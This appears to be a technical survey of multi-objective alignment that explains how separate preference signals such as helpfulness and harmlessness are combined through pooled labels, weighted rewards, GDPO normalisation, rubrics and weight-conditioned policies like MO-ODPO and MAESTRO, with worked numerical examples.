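# Where Preference Signals for Separate Attributes Enter a Model: Rewards, Merging, Weight Averaging and Adapters

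## Attributes, preference weights and the stages of training

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model on several separate judgements of its responses, such as how helpful, harmless, funny or accurate they are. Each of these qualities is an attribute, and a preference signal is a rating, comparison or reward score for a response on one attribute. Attributes conflict. A thorough answer is rarely short, and the safest reply to a risky question is often a refusal, so somebody has to decide how much each attribute counts. The developer also has to choose an integration point, which is the place where the separate signals are combined. This can be the data, the reward, the model's parameters, or the last step, when the model produces its next word. The choice affects how many models the developer must train and store, how far a user can shift the balance afterwards, and how good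 the available compromises are.

### One label, several attributes

Most preference data does not keep attributes apart. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Take the prompt "How do I get rid of a wasp nest in my attic?" Answer A is a long procedure covering insecticide, protective clothing and the best time of day. Answer B advises the person, in two sentences, to stay away from the nest and call a pest controller. Invented scores between 0 and 1 might look like this:

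| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Preference weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each attribute counts. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, answer A totals 0.79 and answer B 0.50. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A drops to 0.58 and B rises to 0.70, so B wins. If harmlessness and brevity split the remaining weight equally, A wins only when helpfulness gets more than about 52 per cent of the total.

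An annotator who marks B has applied a set of weights without recording it, and many different sets would produce the same mark. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

Researchers can recover some of the attributes that a preference label combines. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a text's numerical representation as a few active features, to find a small number of readable features behind the choices in seven preference datasets. In an earlier version of that work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One of the concepts was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers",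 which is not what people collecting judgements of helpfulness usually intend to measure. Recovered names can also be incomplete. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) infers "conciseness" from a choice that depended on a single-line piece of code, and notes that the word alone doesn't show whether the annotator wanted more or less of it.

Alternatively, annotators can judge each attribute separately. Annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) ranked the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, one answer refuses a request and explains the legal risks while the other complies, so the two rankings are opposite. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected both overall and separate labels for the same question-answer pairs. Models trained on the separate labels were markedly safer, but the training algorithm also differed, so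 the labels alone may not explain the gain.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers also call them weights, as in "weight averaging", but they are unrelated to preference weights, which a person chooses. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous body of text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent open model pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and so learns to respond to a request instead of merely continuing the text.

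Next comes preference data. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, and people or other models compare them. From these comparisons the developer usually trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). The standard link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

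where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the annotator actually made. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Stretching them does. Two reward models with differently spread scores will not have equal influence on a sum merely because each has a weight of 0.5.

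In the next stage the language model appears as a policy, written π(y | x): a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The developer adjusts it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

in which the second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises drift away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With several attributes, the simplest reward is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with the preference weights as multipliers. Training one policy on one fixed sum of this kind is scalarised training.

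Three algorithms recur in the experiments:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses and compares the reward for each with the forecast of a second network, the value function. It limits how far one update can push the policy.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation.
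- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It works on the comparison pairs directly, widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response relative to a frozen reference model.

The last stage is generation, when the parameters no longer change. The policy computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one token, and repeats this until the response is complete.

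Recent pipelines no longer follow this simple order. Lambert summarizes the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared as roughly 10,000 instruction examples, then about 100,000 prompts for the reward model and another 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes added many more rounds, along with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The newest popular method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the developer trains separate specialists, then trains one student on its own outputs with the specialists' predictions as the target. Kimi K3 used nine specialists; Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. The Instella-MoE pipeline combines trained models twice, first by averaging checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from runs on different data mixtures, and at the end by this kind of distillation. These systems mostly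 combine skills such as mathematics and coding, but developers face the same choice between training together and training apart for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The integration points

Set against the stages above, the places where a developer can combine attributes are these:

| Stage | What the developer combines | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data and reward | Labels or reward scores, in fixed proportions | One policy with one balance |
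| Policy training | Reward scores, in proportions that vary and form part of the input | One policy with an adjustable balance |
| During either kind of training | Parameters of several reward models, or of several checkpoints | One averaged reward model or policy |
| After policy training | Parameters of separately trained policies, as in rewarded soups | A merged policy for each chosen mixture |
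| Adapters | Small sets of added parameters, trained apart or together | One base model with a changeable mixture of parts |
| Generation | Next-token predictions of several models | A balance that can change with every response |

From the third row down, the developer multiplies trained parts by numbers called mixing coefficients, which need not equal the preference weights. For example, a user may want helpfulness to count for 70 per cent, but a 60/40 mixture of two policies may achieve that best. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) allows either copying the preference weights or trying many mixtures on held-out prompts and keeping the one that scores best.

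The adapter row depends on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large matrix of parameters W₀, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) sets r to 64 and α to 128, which doubles the product BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of that rank has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3 per cent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Keeping an adapter for each attribute therefore takes far less storage than keeping a full model for each.

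### Measuring a set of trade-offs

A method with an adjustable balance yields many policies or settings, each with a score on every attribute. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on all attributes and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other setting dominates, so from any point on the front, improving one attribute makes another worse. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, since better data or a better algorithm might always give better trade-offs. Researchers instead compare the fronts that different methods reach under the same conditions.

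Hypervolume reduces such a front to one number, the area (with two attributes) or volume (with more) that it dominates, measured from a reference point worse than every setting. For example, three settings might score (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness, with the reference point at (0, 0). Each setting dominates the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the three rectangles cover together. This area can be calculated in bands of harmlessness. Between 0 and 1, the covered region extends to a helpfulness of 4, which gives an area of 4. Between 1 and 3, it extends to 3, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. Between 3 and 4, it extends to 1, which adds 1 and brings the total to 11. A fourth setting at (2, 2) would add nothing, because (3, 3) beats it on both attributes.

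The choice of reference point can change which method ranks higher. A rival method with a single setting at (3.5, 3.2) has a hypervolume of 11.2 and narrowly beats the three settings above. If the reference point moves to (−1, −1), the order reverses, with the three settings covering 20 and the single one 18.9. A distant reference point favours methods that reach the extremes. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below the lowest score that any compared method obtained on each attribute, so adding one poor method to the comparison can change every method's hypervolume. Hypervolumes from different papers cannot be used to judge which method is better. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Lee and colleagues report 10.59 for their method, while Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, report 0.8735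 for theirs on one of their base models. The gap reflects different scales and reference points.

One influential paper, by Rame and colleagues, also reverses the usual convention by computing the area above the front, relative to an optimal point, so that lower is better. In the worked example, with an ideal point of (5, 5), that area would be 25 − 11 = 14. Their averaged policies scored 0.367 on news summaries, slightly worse than the 0.340 for policies trained separately on different weighted sums. On summaries of Reddit posts, the averaged policies scored 1.176, slightly better than the 1.186 for the separately trained ones.

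### What to compare

Seven measures matter in choosing an integration point. One is the quality of the trade-offs, usually summarised by hypervolume. Another is the range of control, meaning how much the responses change when the preference weights change. Lee and colleagues asked a single trained policy "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" under three weightings. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game animals. With equal weights, it added advice on local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

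Karouzos and Aletras measure this range as the span between the highest and lowest average score on an attribute. They also count reversals, cases in which giving an attribute more weight lowers its average score. They need averages because scores for single responses can change erratically. On a question about manipulative marketing, their model's harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as weight moved from harmlessness to an even split, then rose to 7.8 when all the weight was on helpfulness. A wide span does not guarantee good compromises between attributes. On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, a method that routes between adapters had an accuracy span of 0.767 on their largest model, against 0.483 for their own jointly trained adapters. Its hypervolume was nevertheless lower, at 0.8233 against 0.8895, because much of the extra range lay at low accuracy.

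Training runs and storage are the easiest requirements to count. To cover eleven weightings, Lee and colleagues used 101.94 hours of GPU time when they trained a separate policy for each, and 18.53 hours when they trained two experts, one per attribute, and averaged them. Karouzos and Aletras needed 33.1 million adapter parameters to store five fixed balances, and 13.2 million to store two adapters that can be mixed in any proportion. The methods also differ in the computation needed to generate text, because a merged policy runs as one model, whereas combining predictions from several policies requires running all of them for every token.

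The remaining two measures, ease of adding an attribute and legibility, are harder to count. The first depends on how much finished work must be redone to include a new preference signal. A policy trained on a fixed sum needs training again, while a collection of experts may need only one addition. Legibility is how well a person can see what each attribute contributes to the result. Rame and colleagues consider it more transparent to choose the balance after training, because with a fixed sum the engineers settle the trade-off beforehand. But a visible coefficient shows only how much of a part went into the mixture. In the jointly trained system of Karouzos and Aletras, every adapter with a nonzero coefficient receives updates from the combined reward, so the adapter assigned to helpfulness can learn about harmlessness too.

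## Combining attribute scores before the policy is trained

A developer can decide how to weigh the attributes before training the policy, either in the preference data or in the reward. Training then proceeds as if there were only one attribute, and the finished policy needs no extra compute to run.

### Pooled labels and separate ratings

Suppose annotators comparing the two answers about the wasp nest prefer A for helpfulness and B for harmlessness. If the developer pools these labels, the same pair appears in the dataset with opposite winners. Let p be the share of labels that favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting difference in reward, d = r(A) − r(B), satisfies σ(d) = p. With equal numbers of labels for each attribute, d = 0, so the reward model gives both answers the same score. If 70 per cent of the labels concern helpfulness, d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in A's favour.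 The share of labels for each attribute therefore determines how much weight it gets, even if nobody chose that share. Pooling also discards the size of each difference, because a label for B counts the same whether B is slightly safer or much safer.

Such conflicts can be common. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries two labels. One marked the summary that human annotators had judged better, and the other automatically marked the shorter summary as more concise. The two labels conflicted in 60 per cent of the pairs.

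Overall judgements are also harder to predict. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same group of workers compare answers overall and mark specific kinds of error. Each task took about six minutes per question, and the workers agreed more often about specific errors than about overall preferences. A reward model trained on the overall comparisons predicted 57.2 per cent of them correctly, against 70.9 per cent for a model that compared only the completeness of answers. The two models predicted different labels, so completeness may just be easier to judge.

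Several datasets score each attribute separately. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 rated responses from 17 models on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. It used a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of every level, so the ratings show how much responses differ, and later users can choose their own rule for combining them. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) applies two such rules to the same data. One accepts a response if it scores at least 4 on both helpfulness and instruction following, and the other requires a 5 on both honesty and truthfulness.

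*HelpSteer* (2023) instead used about 200 human annotators in the United States, who rated responses attribute by attribute after training and a test on 35 samples. The quality checks left 37,120 annotated samples. Later releases collected other kinds of feedback. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators commented on the overall helpfulness of responses and then edited the responses accordingly. Their comments can mention any attribute but don't give a score for each one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains human preference data across many tasks and languages.

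### Weighted sums, from sentences to whole answers

With separate reward models, the developer can explicitly balance the attributes through scalarised training, often called multi-objective RLHF or MORLHF. An influential early version, Wu and colleagues' Fine-Grained RLHF, also gave rewards for parts of an answer. One reward model checked each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and another checked each sentence for factual errors. Both returned +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one. A third scored the completeness of the whole answer at the end. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

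Each attribute's contribution to the total depends on how often it is scored as well as on its weight. A faultless answer with three sentences and six sub-sentences receives 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points for relevance and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for factuality, so relevance contributes more despite its smaller weight. Completeness is scored only once per answer.

The experiment used T5-large, a small model by present standards, to answer questions from supplied passages. By the reward models' own scores, 81.6 per cent of the fine-grained system's sentences were free of factual errors, compared with 78.1 per cent for the system trained on overall preferences. Human judges preferred the fine-grained system's answers in 30.5 per cent of cases and the other system's in 24.5 per cent, and called the rest ties. Separating the attributes was probably not the only cause of the improvement, because in a companion experiment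 with toxicity as the sole attribute, giving a reward for each sentence instead of one for the whole response cut the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081.

Changing the weight on one reward affected several attributes of the answers. When the relevance weight fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens. The share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76 to 86 per cent, while the share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 64 to 43 per cent. With no relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages.

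### Rewards on different scales

Differences in reward scale can distort the balance between attributes, just as the number of segments can. To train models in tool use, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The invented scores below show what can happen when both rewards have a weight of 0.5. The last two columns give each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability.

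| Response | Correctness | Format | Advantage if rewards are summed first (GRPO) | Advantage if rewards are standardised first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | −1.5 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.16 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.98 |

GRPO adds the weighted rewards first and standardises only the total. Correctness varies far more than format here, so response A comes first although it fails the format check. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, reverses the order of operations. It standardises each reward within the group, then applies the weights and adds. Format now has as much influence as correctness, and B comes first. (GDPO also standardises the totals across the whole training batch, a step that the table omits because it leaves the ranking unchanged.)

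A drawback of this procedure is that GDPO gives Response C a positive advantage because of its format, despite its poor correctness score. Standardising also enlarges trivial differences. If four answers are almost equally harmless, the tiny gaps between them count as much as large gaps would in another group. Karouzos and Aletras point out that the scale of each reward depends on the sampled group, so training need not optimise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

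Liu and colleagues designed GDPO mainly to fix a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose the model samples two responses and two rewards can each be 0 or 1. If the first response gets 0 on both rewards and the second gets 1 on only one of them, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the second response gets 1 on both. GDPO assigns −1.41 and 1.41 in the latter case, so satisfying both attributes produces a stronger signal.

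The results below compare the two algorithms on tool use, AIME mathematics competition problems and CodeContests programming problems. In the mathematics and programming tasks, one reward favoured responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
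| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Responses too long | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Responses too long | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Code with bugs | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. On the easier MATH benchmark, GRPO beat GDPO by 0.2 points with the 7B model. On AIME, GDPO mostly limited how far the score fell during training. Before training, the 1.5B model had scored 29.8 per cent, with 91.5 per cent of its responses over the limit. In a separate test on helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras's method reached a higher hypervolume on all four base models when it standardised each reward first. On Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, hypervolume rose from 0.8481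 to 0.8735. Developers have also used GDPO elsewhere, for example in the search agent of *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

Even when attribute scores have equal scales, their weights may not work as intended. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 points, and clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and the model learned the easier attribute first whatever its weight. Changing the reward itself worked better. When a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while overlong responses increased from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

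### Rubrics with many criteria

The attributes so far have been the same for every prompt, whereas a rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, with a reference answer as a guide. For a question about treating severe acidosis, one essential criterion was to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A less important one was to explain why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first.

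In the explicit version of the method, a judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which reward avoiding a typical mistake, 0.9. An answer that meets two essential criteria and avoids one pitfall but misses one important criterion scores 2.9/3.6 ≈ 0.81. In the implicit version, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives one overall grade from 1 to 10.

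The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, the implicit version scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's grade without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 per cent. The multiple-choice result is useful because HealthBench grades by rubric, as the training did.

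A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Training with a judge that had no rubric gave a score of 23.9 per cent, and training with a judge that saw only the reference answer gave 31.7 per cent. Machine-written rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9 per cent, and human-written rubrics gave 34.8 per cent. Much of the improvement over the first judge therefore came from having a reference answer.

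The weights mattered little. In an ablation, removing the importance labels gave 38.8 per cent against 37.2 per cent for the full rubrics, while keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9 per cent. Covering more criteria seems to matter more than weighting them precisely. The implicit version also did better overall than the explicit sum, though nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

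Rubrics can supplement rewards that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The mixture outperformed either kind of reward alone.

### Trade-offs that a fixed sum misses

Scalarised training needs a new policy for every balance of attributes, but Lee and colleagues note that each policy is guaranteed to lie on the Pareto front if all the weights are positive and it truly maximises the weighted sum. If a weight is zero, the policy may not lie on the front, because it may miss an improvement in the ignored attribute that would not have made the others worse.

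The guarantee does not work in reverse, since some points on the front maximise no weighted sum. Take three policies with these average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A at (1, 9), B at (4, 4) and C at (9, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If helpfulness has weight w, their totals are:

- A: 9 − 8w
- B: 4
- C: 1 + 8w

A and C both total 5 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them totals more than 5. B totals 4 at every weight, so it is never selected, although it is the only balanced choice of the three. It lies in a concave part of the front, below the straight line between A and C. If B were at (6, 6), it would lie above that line and have the highest total for every w between 0.375 and 0.625. A different rule, for example maximising the lower of the two scores, would select B even at (4, 4).

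A policy that answers like A half the time and like C the other half avoids the problem on average, because it scores (5, 5), which is better than B on both attributes. But each user still gets an extreme answer rather than a balanced one.

### Changing weights and gradients during training

Some methods intervene while training is under way. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, let the weights change at every step. Their more successful method uses gradients, which here are the directions in parameter space that increase each reward fastest. The influence of attribute i is the inner product of its gradient gᵢ with the sum of all the gradients:

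Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₙ).

The new weight is proportional to wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is the learning rate and μ limits the size of the change. An attribute gains weight if it still has a large gradient or if improving it also helps the others.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the method's changing weights with three sets of fixed weights. The figures are averages over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints of each run. Under GRPO, the changing weights matched the best fixed setting's accuracy of 83.6 per cent, and responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 under fixed weights. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, accuracy was 80.2 per cent, compared with at most 76.4 under fixed weights. With a third algorithm, RLOO, responses were shorter and clearer, but accuracy was one point below the best fixed setting.

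The model learned conciseness quickly, so the method soon moved weight away from it, mostly to accuracy. The method may therefore help mainly by shifting effort away from an attribute that has stopped improving. The results do not show that it reaches concave parts of the Pareto front, and it takes no preference weights from the user. On two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter responses consistently reduced accuracy, and the gains were limited.

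RACO, a method from Chen and colleagues, keeps the user's weights and corrects the direction of each update. It computes a separate DPO loss for each attribute, so the gradients here point towards higher loss and training moves against them. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is (0.6, 0.2), and a small step against it reduces the first loss but increases the second. RACO looks for a nearby direction that does better on the attribute faring worst. If the correction can be up to half as long as the weighted gradient, the new direction is about (0.38, 0.42), and a small step against it reduces both losses. When a correction draws on several gradients, RACO also caps each attribute's share at its preference weight, so that an attribute with a small weight does not dominate the correction.

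With Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO gave the best trade-offs between summary quality and conciseness across five weightings, each of which needed its own training run. When quality had a weight of 0.8 on the Llama model, all the methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. The safety results were less consistent. A GPT-5.1 judge, instructed to put harmlessness first, preferred RACO's responses in 43 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the comparison. Chen and colleagues prove that any point the method converges to is a stationary point of the original weighted loss, where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement. The correction can therefore change which stationary point training reaches, but the weighted loss still determines which points are possible.

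Simple scalarised training remains competitive when one attribute matters much more than the other. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rescaled the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness to equal length before weighting them. On Mistral-7B, this mostly beat scalarised training at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but scalarised training was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8, where the two attributes conflicted less.

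## Training one policy to follow stated preference weights

Scalarised training fixes the balance between attributes before training starts, so a developer who wants eleven balances has to train eleven policies. A conditioned policy, written π(y | x, w), instead takes the preference weights w as input along with the prompt x, and the developer trains it to vary its responses with w. One model then covers every balance, and in the simplest versions a user changes the balance by editing a line of text.

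### Target scores in the prompt

Early versions put target scores into the prompt instead of weights. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from conversations that people had rated on attributes such as quality, toxicity and humour. They converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9, trained a model to predict them, and used it to label about 349,000 conversations that had no such ratings. Then they fine-tuned a language model with 43 billion parameters to reproduce each response, given the prompt and a line of scores such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". This is ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. The model learns what responses with particular scores look like, so a user can later ask for the scores they want.

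The model can learn even from poor responses, because their labels mark them as poor. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on the human-rated conversations without the labels earned 79.7 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2 per cent, and the full method reached 104.2 per cent. Control over single attributes was coarse. On 100 hostile prompts, an automatic toxicity score averaged 0.063 with toxicity set to 0, 0.086 at 3 and 0.104 at 9, so more than half of the change came in the first third of the scale. When asked for a joke, the model replied that it didn't know any if humour was set to 6 or lower, but told one at 9.

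This training does not check whether a response has the scores the user asked for. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version of SteerLM that samples several responses and adds a loss term favouring those that fit the request. Researchers still use the original format as a baseline, as in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) replaced the ten-point labels with reward-model scores, rounded to one decimal place. They standardised each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, wrote the scores after the prompt, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the result. Few responses in the data scored high on several attributes at once, so the researchers had the model answer 20,000 prompts with high target scores, discarded responses that fell below a threshold on every attribute, and trained it again on the rest.

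A target score is not a preference weight. A user who wants helpfulness to count for 70 per cent has not said how helpful the response should be, so the method has to translate, and for that it needs the lowest and highest score of each reward. Suppose both rewards run from −2 to 3 and the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Placing each target in proportion to its weight gives 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5 and 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5. The prompt would then ask for below-average harmlessness, even if a safer answer were just as helpful. Yang and colleagues instead request the maximum for every attribute whose weight is at least 1/n, where n is the number of attributes, and set the others to

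target = n × w × (max − min) + min.

In the example, the targets become 3 and 2 × 0.3 × 5 − 2 = 1. This rule gave better fronts than the proportional one. It still depends on limits taken from the training data, so one outlying score can move every target. The maximum in that data may also be too low once the model has improved.

In the original experiments, Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs than both scalarised training and rewarded soups. It used 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five scalarised policies. Later comparisons, described below, have been less favourable.

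### Weights in the prompt or in the parameters

Later methods give the policy the weights themselves and train it with rewards. They share one objective:

maximise over θ: E_{w∼p} E_{x, y∼π_θ(·|x,w)} [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)].

Each training step samples a prompt and a set of preference weights, with the weights drawn from a distribution p. The policy receives both as input, and the same weights multiply the rewards for its response. Without the weights as input, the policy could at best optimize for their average, and it would not learn to use them if the reward weighting stayed fixed.

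Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP), developed a general framework for such training. In its prompt variant, the weights are part of the text. In its parameter variant, the developer keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each attribute and blends the copies for every request:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ,

while all attributes share the remaining parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts this kind of conditioning to make a model's sensitivity to risk adjustable, locates the blended parameters in the attention layers. Rewarded soups applies the same formula to policies that have finished training separately. CLP draws new weights throughout training and rewards the blend itself, so the intermediate settings receive training too. On two summarisation datasets, its trade-offs dominated those of earlier methods.

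Blending parameters for each request makes the model more expensive to serve, especially when every user wants a different balance. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model the weights only through the prompt. Its method, MO-ODPO, puts the weights before the user's request and samples two responses. It then uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of each response's rewards, labels the response with the higher sum as preferred, and applies the DPO loss to the pair.

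In the wasp-nest example from the first section, answer A scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and answer B the reverse. If the prefix gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8, A totals 0.80 and B 0.50, so A is preferred. If the prefix gives it 0.2, the totals swap and B is preferred. Pooled labels of this kind cancelled out in an ordinary reward model, but here the prefix distinguishes the two cases. The label does not record the size of the gap, so for this pair a weight of 0.55 has the same effect as 0.95. Gradual control can arise only because the preferred answer switches at different weights for other pairs. If one response is better on both attributes, the label is the same for every w, and the pair provides no training signal about the balance.

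Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with PaLM 2 models on the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness and between summary quality and factual consistency. Its Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned policy trained by reinforcement learning. Averaging two policies, each trained with online DPO on one reward, gave higher scores than MO-ODPO at the extremes but worse compromises between them. Rewards-in-Context had a well-spread front early in training and then stopped improving, while MO-ODPO's front was narrow after one pass through the data and widened with further training.

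### Why the distribution of weights matters

The choice of p matters because one set of parameters serves every weighting and training is short, so the policy can do worse on weightings that rarely come up. If it could learn the best behaviour for each weighting independently, the choice would hardly matter, provided p covered them all.

Suppose 90 per cent of the sampled preference weights are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent are hard. One policy gets a weighted reward of 2.2 on the easy weights and 0.8 on the hard ones, while a second gets 2.0 and 1.0. Their averages are 2.06 and 1.90, so the common objective favors the first policy even though it does worse on the hard weights.

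Most of these methods draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two attributes, the distribution has two positive parameters, α₁ and α₂. When both are 1, every split is equally likely, and one attribute gets more than 90 per cent of the weight in 20 per cent of draws. This happens in about 41 per cent of draws when both are 0.5, and in about 0.2 per cent when both are 5.

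No setting has worked well for every task. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Gupta and colleagues found that low values produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. For summaries, high values made the policy give much the same response at every weighting. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed distributions and found that (5, 5) gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

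### MAESTRO: letting training choose the weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. The objective becomes

max over θ, min over α: E_{w∼Dir(α)} [weighted reward of π_θ at w].

Training updates the policy to raise the reward, while an opposing update, the adversary, shifts the distribution of weightings towards those where the reward is low. The prompt starts with the weights as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," followed by a short explanation of each attribute and an instruction to prioritise those with higher weights.

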